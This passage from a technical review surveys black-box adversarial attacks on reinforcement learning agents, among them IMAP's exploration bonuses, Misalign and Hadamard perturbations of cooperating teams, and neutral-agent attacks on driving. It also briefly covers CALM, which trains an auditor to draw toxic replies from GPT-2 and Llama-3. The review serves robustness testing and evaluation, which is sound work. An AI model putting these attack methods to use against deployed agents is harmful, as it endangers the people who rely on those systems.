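Error in the surrogate also makes a failed attack hard to interpret, because the victim may be robust or the surrogate may be a poor copy. Only an experimenter who owns the victim can check, by rerunning the attack with the victim's real network in place of the surrogate, as Wu and colleagues did.

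## Attacks that use neither: exploration in place of inside information

A strict attacker that trains no surrogate victim learns only from the surrogate reward, so it makes no progress until the victim first fails. If the victim wins every game, the attacker's value function soon predicts that result, every advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is close to zero, and PPO has no signal favouring one action over another.

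Most attacks rely on chance to produce the first failure, because the attacker draws its actions at random from a bell curve. These random variations are independent from one step to the next, so they mostly cancel out. Suppose a robot falls only if the attacker shifts its tilt reading in the same direction for 30 steps in a row, and each random shift goes that way half the time. Any given run of 30 steps then has about a one in a billion chance of making the robot fall. In 5 million steps of training, the chance of even one fall is less than 1 in 200.

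The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning in general. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that an agent with sparse rewards may never learn a workable policy, and that a common remedy is an intrinsic bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Zheng and colleagues apply this remedy to strict attacks and call the result the Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP). The attacker maximises

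$$J^{\text{IMAP}}(\pi_\alpha) = J(\pi_\alpha) + \tau_k\, J_I(d).$$

Here $J$ is the attack objective, the negative of the victim's success. $J_I$ is an exploration term that depends on $d(s)$, how often play visits each state $s$, and $\tau_k$ is the weight of exploration in training round $k$.

### Four ways to explore

IMAP comes in four versions, each with its own exploration term. *State coverage* is the entropy of the states that the current attacker produces:

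$$J_{\text{SC}} = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

The entropy is highest when play spreads evenly over all possible states. In a maze, for example, the attacker would try to make the victim wander the whole map instead of heading for the exit.

*Policy coverage* applies the same formula to every state the attacker has ever produced. If $d_i$ describes the states visited in round $i$, then

$$\rho(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i(s), \qquad J_{\text{PC}} = -\sum_s \rho(s)\ln\rho(s).$$

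An attacker rewarded for state coverage can keep returning to the same corner of the maze as long as it visits varied states in each round. Policy coverage gives little reward for corners the attacker has already explored, which pushes it toward places it hasn't visited.

*Risk* rewards the attacker for bringing the victim close to one particular state $s^*$:

$$J_{\text{R}} = -\sum_s d(s)\,\big\|\Pi_\nu(s) - s^*\big\|.$$

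$\Pi_\nu(s)$ is the victim's part of the full state. The attacker should choose an $s^*$ in which the victim is vulnerable, but a strict attacker doesn't know one, so Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state. They reason that every failed attempt passes through it. Every successful attempt does too, so the term is in effect a guess that a victim held near its starting state will fail.

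*Divergence* ignores the victim and rewards the attacker for acting differently from before:

$$J_{\text{D}} = \sum_s d(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_m(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The network $\pi_m$ imitates the attacker's own past policies. It is not a surrogate victim, because it contains no information about how the victim behaves.

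In two-player games, the attacker can explore its own states, the victim's states, or both. For each of the two coverage terms, Zheng and colleagues calculate coverage separately for each player and combine the results with weights $1-\xi$ for the attacker and $\xi$ for the victim.

### Turning novelty into a reward

The attacker cannot count visits to a state, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously and the same state almost never occurs twice. IMAP estimates how common a state is from its distance to similar ones:

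$$d(s) \approx \frac{1}{\|s - s^*_{\mathcal D}\|}.$$

The state $s^*_{\mathcal D}$ is the $K$-th nearest state to $s$ in a stored set $\mathcal D$. If that neighbour is far away, the attacker has rarely been near $s$. State coverage uses a set $\mathcal D$ that holds only states from the latest round of play, while policy coverage uses a set $\mathcal B$ that holds the states from every round. Zheng and colleagues chose this method over a neural network's prediction errors because such networks can forget what they learned earlier, which makes old states look new again.

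PPO needs a reward for each step, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution. IMAP therefore uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces a curved objective with its slope at the current point. The slope of $J_I$ with respect to $d(s)$ becomes the bonus for visiting $s$. For state coverage this gives

$$r_I(s) = -\ln d(s) - 1 \approx \ln\|s - s^*_{\mathcal D}\| - 1,$$

and policy coverage has the same formula with $\mathcal B$ in place of $\mathcal D$. (A proper density estimate would raise the distance to the power of the number of dimensions, but after the logarithm this only multiplies the bonus by a constant.)

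For example, suppose the state is the victim's position on a track, and $K=1$. In the latest round, the victim was at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres. With state coverage, the position at 10 metres has its nearest neighbour 8 metres away, so its bonus is $\ln 8 - 1 \approx 1.1$. The bonus for the position at 1 metre is $\ln 1 - 1 = -1$. Suppose the victim also reached 9.5 metres in an earlier round. With policy coverage, the position at 10 metres then has a neighbour only half a metre away, and its bonus falls to $\ln 0.5 - 1 \approx -1.7$.

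The attacker learns two value functions of its own, one for the surrogate reward and one for the bonus. These give two advantages, $\hat A_E$ and $\hat A_I$, and PPO uses $\hat A_E + \tau_k \hat A_I$ in place of the usual single advantage. The calculation needs only the attacker's own policy and the states the attacker has already seen. The attacker does have to see the full state, because otherwise it could not tell whether the victim is somewhere new. It also has to store every state for policy coverage, up to 5 million in a full training run.

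### Keeping the bonus from taking over

An attacker rewarded for novelty may pursue it at the expense of making the victim fail. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes this as a known fault of intrinsic bonuses, which can change the optimal policy. One fix is to choose in advance how the weight $\tau_k$ shrinks, but finding a good schedule for each task takes many training runs.

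Zheng and colleagues instead adjust the weight during training, with a rule they call bias reduction. It starts from the requirement that a new attacker $\pi_\alpha$ should do no worse than the last one, $J(\pi_\alpha) \ge J(\pi_k)$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a standard tool for handling such constraints, puts a price on breaking the requirement:

$$J(\pi_\alpha) + J_I(d) + \lambda\big(J(\pi_\alpha) - J(\pi_k)\big).$$

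Dividing by $1+\lambda$ and dropping the constant leaves the IMAP objective with

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,\big(J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the weight reacts. The multiplier starts at $\lambda_0 = 0$, so exploration has its full weight of 1. The table applies the rule to five invented rounds with $\eta = 10$. $J$ equals the attack success rate minus 1, so both change by the same amount.

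| Round | Attack success rate | Change in $J$ | $\lambda$ | Weight $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.06 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 24% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 28% | +0.04 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 35% | +0.07 | 0 | 1 |

In the last round the formula gives −0.5, and the rule sets $\lambda$ back to zero.

The weight thus shrinks when the attack gets worse, and stays where it is when the attack merely stops improving. If $\lambda$ never drops below zero, the updates add up to

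$$\lambda_k = \eta\Big(\max_{j\le k} J(\pi_j) - J(\pi_k)\Big),$$

which is the gap between the attacker's best result so far and its present one. An attacker that has never made the victim fail has no gap, so it explores at full weight, as it should. But an attacker that has settled at its best result also keeps the full bonus. Zheng and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to grow during training and to move the attacker from exploring to exploiting what it has found. The formula does not guarantee this, although noise may help. The best measured result will often come from a lucky batch of games, and $\lambda$ then stays above zero.

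### Nine tasks with sparse rewards

Zheng and colleagues compared IMAP with SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' attack on observations, on nine tasks that reward the victim only for reaching a goal. In most of the six locomotion tasks, a simulated robot has to cross a distant line, and in one a humanoid has to stand up. In two navigation tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, and in the last task a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. Both attacks perturb the victim's observations within the same limit and learn from the same surrogate reward. The main difference is that SA-RL relies on random variation to explore.

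The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes. They are close to the victim's success rate, but can fall slightly below zero. Lower scores mean stronger attacks. The last column shows the result with bias reduction, for the exploration term in brackets.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | With bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseHopper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 (policy coverage) |
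| SparseWalker2d | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 (risk) |
| SparseHalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 (state coverage) |
| SparseAnt | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 (divergence) |
| SparseHumanoidStandup | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 (policy coverage) |
| SparseHumanoid | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 (policy coverage) |
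| AntUMaze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 (policy coverage) |
| Ant4Rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 (risk) |
| FetchReach | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 (policy coverage) |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Random perturbations lowered the average only to 0.96, so not every disturbance makes these victims fail. SA-RL still greatly reduced the score in most of the tasks. On SparseHopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, it cut the score to 0.01, so exploration could lower it almost no further.

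Exploration made the largest difference where SA-RL had learned little. On SparseWalker2d, SA-RL left the two-legged robot with a score of 0.85 after 5 million steps, while the risk version lowered it to −0.04 in half a million. On SparseHumanoidStandup, SA-RL lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.88, while policy coverage had already lowered it to about 0.4 after 2.5 million steps. In both tasks, random variation probably produced too few failures for SA-RL to learn from.

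Policy coverage has the best average of the four terms, 0.28 against 0.40 for SA-RL (though the nine printed scores average 0.27). But it beat SA-RL in only five of the nine tasks, and did slightly worse in both mazes and clearly worse on SparseHopper and SparseAnt. Zheng and colleagues write that IMAP dominates SA-RL in all nine tasks. That holds only when SA-RL is compared with the best version of IMAP for each task, and on SparseAnt even that version is ahead by just 0.02, about what chance could produce over 1,000 episodes.

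Bias reduction had mixed results too. It strengthened the risk version in Ant4Rooms, lowering the score from 0.74 to 0.22, and the policy coverage version in AntUMaze, lowering it from 0.37 to 0.19. But on SparseWalker2d it raised the risk version's score from −0.04 to 0.80, undoing nearly the whole attack. A temporary fall in success may have reduced the bonus just when the attacker needed it, or the run may have been unlucky. The last column's average of 0.21 isn't directly comparable with the average of any single version without bias reduction, because that column picks the term separately for each task. Picking the best version without bias reduction in the same way gives a lower average of 0.11.

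### Why no exploration term wins everywhere

Each term replaces knowledge that a strict attacker lacks with a guess about where the victim fails. The guess behind Risk is the most specific. Risk was the best of the four versions for Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the three robots that run upright. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such robots are unstable and fall easily when disturbed, so an attacker that holds them back soon finds a way to topple them.

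Where this guess was wrong, risk did worse than no exploration. The victim still scored 0.97 in AntUMaze and 0.98 in SparseHalfCheetah, hardly different from no attack. A four-legged robot can spend a long time near the entrance of a maze and still get out. The score of 0.99 in SparseHumanoidStandup is harder to explain, because the humanoid starts on the ground and fails if it stays there, and the risk term rewards keeping it there. Perhaps the perturbations were too small to keep the victim down, so the bonus hardly varied between attempts.

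The coverage terms rest on weaker assumptions and fail less badly, but an attacker using them can waste effort on states that are new and harmless. Divergence is based only on the assumption that different attacks will have different effects. It was the best of the four in both mazes but had almost no effect on SparseWalker2d, perhaps because small changes in the attacker's output all lead to the same steady walk.

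A strict attacker cannot tell in advance which term will work best against its victim, but it already observes whether its attacks succeed, so it can try several terms and keep the one with the highest success rate. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage and then trying the others. They advise against combining terms because the terms could conflict.

Trying more versions costs more games. Running all four terms with and without bias reduction takes eight times as many steps, 40 million instead of 5 million for each task. The results above give a rough idea of what the attacker gets in return:

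| Strategy | Training runs per task | Average victim score |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 1 | 0.40 |
| Policy coverage only | 1 | 0.28 |
| Best of the four terms | 4 | 0.11 |
| Best of the four, with or without bias reduction | 8 | 0.09 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first four runs. The comparison with SA-RL is fair only in the second row, where both attacks get one run. An attacker could train SA-RL four times from different random starts and keep the best result, which would probably lower its 0.40 too.

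### Two competitive games

In the two competitive games, Zheng and colleagues used policy coverage with bias reduction and compared it with their own re-run of the founding attack.

| Game | Founding attack, re-run | IMAP |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 59.64% | 83.91% |
| Kick and Defend | 47.02% | 56.96% |

The blocker in You Shall Not Pass also learned to win differently, by intercepting the runner and knocking it down instead of lying on the ground. This is much closer to how the game is meant to be played. In Kick and Defend, the attacker is the goalkeeper and has to stay inside a small square in front of the goal. This leaves it fewer new states to reach, which may be why it gained less.

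IMAP's advantage in You Shall Not Pass depends heavily on how well the original attack by Gleave and colleagues performs. They reported an 86% success rate for the best of their five attackers, slightly higher than IMAP's. IMAP's 24-point gain is still meaningful because the same team measured both attacks in that comparison, but it is unclear whether exploration reaches success rates that repeated runs of the older attack could not.

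A further test varied $\xi$, which divides exploration between the attacker's states and the victim's. By the paper's formula, the attacker explores only its own states at $\xi = 0$ and only the victim's at $\xi = 1$. The attack worked well with $\xi$ at 0.5 and at 1, but at 0 its success rate fell to about 60%, the level of the founding attack. The gain therefore seems to come from exploring the victim's states. Zheng and colleagues write instead that coverage of the attacker's own states is critical, which doesn't fit their formula. If the formula is right, new postures for the blocker help little unless they also put the runner in a new situation. The test also suggests that bias reduction was not the source of the gain, assuming it stayed on throughout.

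Gong and colleagues also reward their attacker for curiosity about the victim, but it needs the victim's rewards to learn which new states matter. IMAP's bonus uses only raw states, yet IMAP won 84% of its You Shall Not Pass games, compared with 76% for their attack. An attacker can therefore reach that win rate without the victim's rewards, though these rewards might still help a curious attacker, since the two results come from different teams' experiments.

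### From robots to text

CALM, the later method by Zheng and colleagues for auditing language models, carries policy coverage over from states to words. Let $P(h)$ be how often the auditor currently uses the word with vector $h$, and $\rho(h)$ how often it has used it over all rounds. CALM maximises $\sum\sqrt{P/\rho}$, and the slope gives a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(h)\,\rho(h)}}.$$

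A word earns most if it is rare in both the latest prompts and the whole history.

CALM estimates these frequencies using prediction errors, which IMAP had rejected. One likely reason for this choice is that words repeat exactly. After $K$ uses of a word, its $K$-th nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so the distance is the same for a word used ten times as for one used ten thousand times.

As before, whether the bonus helped depended on the task. When the auditor only had to make the target produce a name from a list, ordinary reinforcement learning also succeeded, and CALM mainly gave steadier results. When the auditor had to get a toxic reply to a harmless prompt, CALM beat the other methods by more than 35% with GPT-2 as the target and by more than 50% with Llama-3. Rewarding novelty was not enough by itself, since an adapted version of Hong and colleagues' bonus, which rewards whole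 sentences for being different, did worse on this task than ordinary reinforcement learning with no bonus.

### Demonstrations instead of exploration

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) avoids the search for a first failure by showing the attacker what it should achieve. The attacker perturbs observations to make the victim follow a particular behavior. For example, it might want a self-driving car to slow down at a certain junction and cause a traffic jam, or to drive past a certain shop, goals that have little to do with the victim's reward.

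The attacker starts with a few recordings of the desired behavior. A discriminator network then compares pairs of states and actions from the recordings with pairs produced by the victim under attack, and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the victim. The attacker's reward is

$$r = -\log D(s,a).$$

If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to the behavior coming from the attacked victim, the reward is about 0.1. If the victim's behavior resembles the recordings closely enough to lower that probability to 10%, the reward is about 2.3. The attacker gets this feedback at every step, so it can make progress long before the victim behaves exactly as intended.

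AdapAM also trains a discriminator, but uses it to build copies of the victims, which Yamabe and colleagues do not need. They prove that the best attacker is the solution to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the fixed victim is part of the environment. This is much like SA-RL, except that the reward comes from the discriminator.

In the black-box version, the attacker sees the victim's inputs and actions. In the "no-box" version, the attacker sees only the inputs, and the discriminator compares each state with the next one instead of using actions. Neither version requires the victim's rewards or parameters, so both fit the strict definition. Yamabe and colleagues report that even the no-box version was competitive with white-box attacks in tests on robot arms, simulated robots and small grid worlds.

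The demonstrations replace exploration only if the attacker already knows what behavior it wants and can demonstrate it. A person can easily record a car slowing at a junction, but showing how a 17-joint runner should fall over is harder. The recorded behavior must also be one that small perturbations can induce. IMAP can find failures that nobody had thought of, which matters more if the purpose is to test a victim.

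### Better feedback from public knowledge

An attacker can also use what it knows about the task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker gets a large reward at the end of an episode if the victims haven't completed their mission, and nothing if they have. This reward differs from the surrogate reward only in its scale and a constant. The paper also defines "failure paths", different ways the mission can go wrong, and one version of the reward gives the attacker credit for progress along them. The attacker doesn't need the victims' reward function for this, but someone has to work out the failure paths first.

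Jiang and colleagues give this job to a language model. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four candidate reward functions as code. An attacker trains briefly on each one, and GPT-4o then picks the best function and uses the record of that training to write four more. After four rounds, the final function for You Shall Not Pass rewards the blocker for staying upright and getting in front of the runner. As the blocker wins more often, the weight shifts from staying upright to blocking.

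With this reward the attacker won 80% of games, compared with 51% for the founding attack and 74% for Guo and colleagues' attack in the same experiment. Further training focused on critical moments raised its win rate to 85%. However, the attack is not strict, because the reward function subtracts a tenth of the victim's own reward and the instructions allow the language model to write code that queries the victim's policy on altered observations. The further training also uses a surrogate victim. A strict version of the first stage seems possible, since most of the final reward depends only on positions, speeds, effort and the result of the game, but the attacker that won 80% of games was trained with the victim's reward included.

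### Paying in games

All the strict methods here make up for missing information by playing against the victim, often millions of times. Some recent attacks need less of this play because they relax the other restrictions. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks agents that act on images, learns a model of the environment and trains on play simulated in that model, so it needs fewer queries to the victim. But it also trains a "shadow" critic on the victim's rewards to estimate how much damage a perturbation does, so it is a relaxed attack even though it is labeled black-box.

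*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) criticises Yamabe and colleagues' attack because the victim has to take part in the training. Its own attacker never queries the victim while training models or searching for perturbations. The attacker studies recordings of safe behavior, infers which situations a safe robot avoids, and looks for perturbations that lead the victim into them. This search requires a surrogate policy, so the attack again depends on perturbations transferring from the surrogate to the victim. Andam and colleagues drop the surrogate too, for attackers that cannot collect the data to train one.

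## Attackers with less access than the strict definition allows

Even under the strict definition, an attacker can see the full state, find out whether each attempt worked, and play against the victim millions of times. Real attackers may lack any of these abilities.

Andam and colleagues give attackers the least information. Their attackers perturb the observations of a team of cooperating agents. One attacker can read the whole team's observations but not its actions or rewards, and the other can read none of these. Both know the number of agents, how many numbers each observation contains and the range of those numbers. Neither can query the agents' policies or use the training environment, and without the team's actions neither can train a surrogate victim by imitation.

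### Making teammates disagree

An attacker with no surrogate and no success signal needs some other way to choose its perturbations. Andam and colleagues exploit teammates' need for consistent information. In StarCraft combat, for example, a team often does best when all its units shoot at the weakest enemy. If each unit sees a different enemy as the weakest, they spread their fire.

The first attack, *Misalign*, measures consistency with a neural network $f_\theta$, which predicts each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the others, $o_{-i}$. The attacker records the team at work and trains the network to minimise its average error over the $n$ agents:

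$$\mathcal L(\mathbf o;\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i\big\|_2^2.$$

It then freezes the network. At every step of the attack, it looks for the perturbations that make the same error as large as possible:

$$\boldsymbol\delta = \arg\max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L(\mathbf o+\boldsymbol\delta;\theta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each number in each observation. The attacker approximates the maximum by taking ten small steps along the gradient of its own network.

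Suppose two agents must catch a target together, and each observes the target's coordinates. The target is at (4, 6), and the attacker can shift each observed coordinate by up to 0.5. The two observations normally match, so a well-trained network predicts that each agent sees what the other sees. The attacker maximizes the prediction error by moving the observations as far apart as possible, for instance to (4.5, 6.5) and (3.5, 5.5). This raises $\mathcal L$ from 0 to 2, and the agents may head for different places.

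The second attacker cannot calculate this because it does not know what the agents observe. Its attack, *Hadamard*, pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions. Opposite directions would separate two agents further, but no three directions are all opposite to one another. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. The attacker takes one row for each agent and multiplies it by the limit:

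$$\boldsymbol\delta = \varepsilon\tilde{\mathbf H}, \qquad \delta_i^\top\delta_j = 0 \ \text{ for } i\ne j.$$

For the two agents above, this gives

$$\boldsymbol\delta = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

so one agent sees the target at (4.5, 6.5) and the other at (4.5, 5.5). They disagree about the second coordinate but not the first, and $\mathcal L$ is 1, half of what Misalign achieved. In larger matrices, too, any two rows differ in exactly half of their entries. The construction works only for lengths that are powers of two, so the attack leaves any remaining entries alone. In a foraging game with 15 numbers per observation, it changes eight.

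### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten foraging tasks, in which agents collect food on a grid; six warehouse tasks, in which robots fetch shelves; and six StarCraft battles with 5 to 27 agents. They compared the two attacks with a white-box attack, an imitation attack and random noise. The white-box attack used the agents' real policies to make their preferred actions less likely, and the imitation attack did the same with a surrogate. The researchers tried five kinds of noise and reported the most damaging one at each perturbation size. Misalign and the imitation attack each had 5,000 recorded steps to learn from.

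Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the imitation attack in six of the ten foraging tasks. Both did the most damage where agents could pick up food only by acting together. They came close to the imitation attack in five of the six warehouse tasks. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many perturbation sizes, and in two it came very close to the white-box attack.

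Hadamard always beat random noise in the warehouse but was hardly better in three of the StarCraft battles. One reason may be that long rows of random signs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so making them exactly perpendicular adds little. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the warehouse observations are about as long as the StarCraft ones.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The imitation attack had little data compared with earlier surrogates for image-based games, which learned from millions of steps. The white-box attack considers only the current action, as did the attacks that SA-RL outperformed on robots. The six-out-of-ten result counts the better of the two attacks in each task. An attacker that never sees a reward would struggle to tell which attack is better, although the first attacker might be able to infer it from the team's observations.

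Misalign needs very little data. Andam and colleagues varied the recordings from 1,000 to 100,000 steps and found that 1,000 were enough for a strong attack and that more did not consistently help. The network only has to learn how the observations relate to one another, which is probably easier than learning how the agents act.

The attacker can use the same network to choose which agents to attack, picking those whose observations are easiest to predict, on the theory that they hold the information most of the team shares. Misalign stayed effective when it perturbed at least half of the agents. Choosing Hadamard's targets this way instead of at random lowered the team's return by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in foraging and by about 6% in the other two groups of tasks. But this requires reading the observations, so the second attacker can't do it.

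Some attacks only slowed a team. With the largest perturbations, Misalign made foraging episodes between 12% and 286% longer. A surrogate reward based on success would not reflect a delay if the team still finished in time, even though a slower robot team costs more to run.

Both attacks require a team that depends on shared information. They don't apply to a single robot, which has no teammate to disagree with, and Misalign weakens when the agents' views overlap little, because the network then has less to learn from. Both attackers must also be able to alter observations, and in the main tests they altered every agent's observation at every step. Andam and colleagues compare the second attacker to someone who feeds false signals to a GPS receiver or a laser sensor. False signals could plausibly tamper with a sensor without reading it, but shifting every number in an observation by a chosen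 amount would take much finer control.

### Opponents with a limited view

An attacker who controls an opponent may not see the whole game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a chase game, where the victims are a team of predators and the attacker controls faster prey that try to avoid them. The prey may lose sight of predators at random, see only those within a certain distance, or be unable to see into a forest. The attacker still observes how often the predators catch its prey, so it can tell how well its attack is working.

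A single policy performs poorly when the view keeps changing, so Ma and colleagues use a separate policy for each number of predators in view. Against three predators, each prey has four policies and switches between them during play. However, some numbers of visible predators are rare. In one case, there were no predators in view in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and three in 65%, which left little data for the zero- and one-predator policies.

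The attack therefore copies some of the data from one situation to another. If situation $k$ accounts for a share $q_k$ of all steps, the probability of copying a step from situation $j$ to situation $k$ is

$$p_{j\to k} = \begin{cases}\mathrm{clip}\big((\lambda - q_k + \sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt m},\,0,\,1\big) & \text{if } q_k\le\lambda,\\[2pt] \sigma^{|j-k|/\sqrt m} & \text{if } q_k>\lambda.\end{cases}$$

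Here $m$ is the number of situations, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shares (about 0.24 for the shares above) and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The policy for no visible predators receives about 84% of the steps recorded with one predator in view, but only 59% of those with all three. Rare situations therefore get more data, mostly from similar ones.

The table shows how three predators fared in a game against two prey that failed to see a predator a quarter of the time.

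| How the prey behave | Episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rule | 90% | 12.6 |
| Trained by self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Founding attack, adapted to teams | 78% | 7.8 |
| Separate policies only | 83% | 8.4 |
| Separate policies and copied data | 62% | 3.7 |
| Full attack, which also keeps the best version of each policy | 58% | 3.1 |

Splitting the game without copying data did worse than not splitting it. Averaged over many team sizes and settings, the full attack cut the predators' performance, which combines catches and collisions, to 52–59% of its level against the simple prey.

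The attack also worked when the prey could not see the predators. In the same game of two against three, the predators made a catch in 64% of episodes against blind prey and 63% against prey with a full view. Ma and colleagues observed that the prey typically fled to the edges of the map at top speed, in different directions, and stayed there. Prey can do this while knowing little about where the predators are, so a limited view may matter more in games that require precise reactions. The strategy seems to exploit something about trained predators, because it made the prey slightly easier to catch when the predators followed a simple rule instead.

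In a separate test, Ma and colleagues also dropped the assumption of a fixed victim by letting the predators switch among several policies. The attack lost less than 0.3% of its effect when the attacker had trained against all of those policies. When the attacker had trained against only a third of them, the attack weakened in 26 of 30 settings, by up to 43%.

### Attackers outside the contest

The attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* share an environment with the victims but belong to neither side and may not harm the victims directly. The paper's example is a company that puts its own cars on the road to make a rival's self-driving cars crash. In StarCraft, the attackers are extra units that stand or move around while the victims fight the game's built-in opponent.

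These attackers see only their own surroundings during an episode and learn how the victims fared when it ends. To turn that one result into feedback for each step, they train a network $M$ with a memory of earlier observations. It assigns a reward to each of the attackers' partial observations $o_t$, and training makes these rewards add up to the final result $R$:

$$\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(o_t)\Big)^2.$$

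Any way of dividing up $R$ fits a single episode equally well, so the network can learn which moments matter only by comparing many episodes. For example, it could learn that the victims usually lose after a neutral unit blocks a narrow passage.

| Task | Victims' success rate without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one against 30 | 100% | 10% |
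| StarCraft, eight against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Attacks with more neutral agents worked better. The results are striking for agents that cannot fight, but the victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random, so any organised behaviour would have been unfamiliar. The founding experiment included a control for unfamiliarity, but none is reported for the neutral-agent experiments. One such control would be units that park in the victims' way.

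In the eight-against-eight battle, two neutral attackers needed 2 million training episodes, compared with 18 million when they learned from the victims' negated reward. They therefore did not need access to that reward or to most of the state, but they still needed a very large number of attempts.

### How many trials each attack needs

The table compares how much contact with the victim each attack needed. Because the units and tasks vary, only large differences mean much.

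| Attack | Task | Contact with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, black-box control | Simulated football | 50 million steps |
| Gleave and colleagues | You Shall Not Pass | 20 million steps |
| Wu and colleagues | You Shall Not Pass | 11 million steps to reach a 50% win rate |
| Zheng and colleagues | Robots with sparse rewards | 5 million steps, though half a million were enough in one task |
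| Inkawhich and colleagues | Atari games | Roughly 5 million recorded steps |
| *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* | StarCraft, eight against eight | 2 million episodes |
| *SEBA* | Robots controlled from images | 800,000 queries |
| Ma and colleagues | Predators and prey | About 20,000 steps |
| CALM | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 to 15,000 queries |
| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | Cooperating teams | 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps |
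| Andam and colleagues, Hadamard | Cooperating teams | None before the attack |

The recorded steps come from watching the victim operate normally, so collecting them involves no failed attacks that anyone could notice. In most of the other rows, the attacker has to keep trying to make the victim fail.

Attackers can reduce the number of trials they need by exploring better, as Zheng and colleagues do, or by using the victim's rewards and a learned model of the environment, as in *SEBA*. On image-based robot tasks, SEBA used 160,000 steps in the real environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. Zhang and colleagues' attack, adapted to images, used about 4 million of each and did less damage. Without the learned model, SEBA needed 800,000 steps in the real environment but the same number of queries, because the attacker has to query the victim for its actions even in a simulated environment.

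Some attacks also make queries after training. In the same experiments, two methods that search for a new perturbation at each step made 202 and 400 queries per step, while SEBA made none during the attack. A limit on queries per second would stop those two methods but not SEBA.

When an attacker can run many trials, hiding the victim's internals may only slow the attack. In Casper and colleagues' football experiment, the black-box attacker made up for much of its missing information by playing ten times as long. It could not have done this if the victim's owner had limited every attacker to 5 million steps.

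A cap is especially restrictive for an attacker that learns only from success. Suppose a victim has a weakness that an untrained attacker would hit by chance once in 10,000 games. Over 40,000 games, roughly the number in the founding experiment, the chance of hitting it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{40{,}000} \approx 98\%.$$

Over 100 games it is about 1%. An attacker with the parameters could search for the weakness by calculation before playing any games. A strict attacker can't see the parameters and has to rely on trials, so a cap on trials limits what it can learn.

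Trials outside a simulator are also slow and conspicuous. At one episode a minute, the neutral attackers' 2 million episodes would take nearly four years. The attacker would have to cause failures to learn from them, and even a 1% success rate over 40,000 games means 400 failures that the victim's owner could notice. Repeated crashes at one junction would probably lead to an investigation long before the attacker finished training.

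None of this protects a victim that the attacker can run privately. Ma and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may ship the same policy in every robot or drone and leave it unchanged for months or years. An attacker who buys one can experiment on it unobserved, even if its parameters are encrypted, and then use the resulting attack against other customers. Similarly, the researchers who attacked KataGo trained their attack on their own copies of the program before one of them used the strategy on a public server. Limiting users of that server to a few games a day would not have made the weakness harder to find.

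## What strict black-box attacks show about an agent's robustness

The purpose of testing an agent with these attacks is to learn how badly it could do. Let $G(\alpha)$ be the victim's average return against an attacker $\alpha$, and let $\mathcal A$ contain every attacker that the threat model allows. The worst case is the lowest of these averages, and any attacker $\hat\alpha$ that someone has actually trained puts an upper bound on it:

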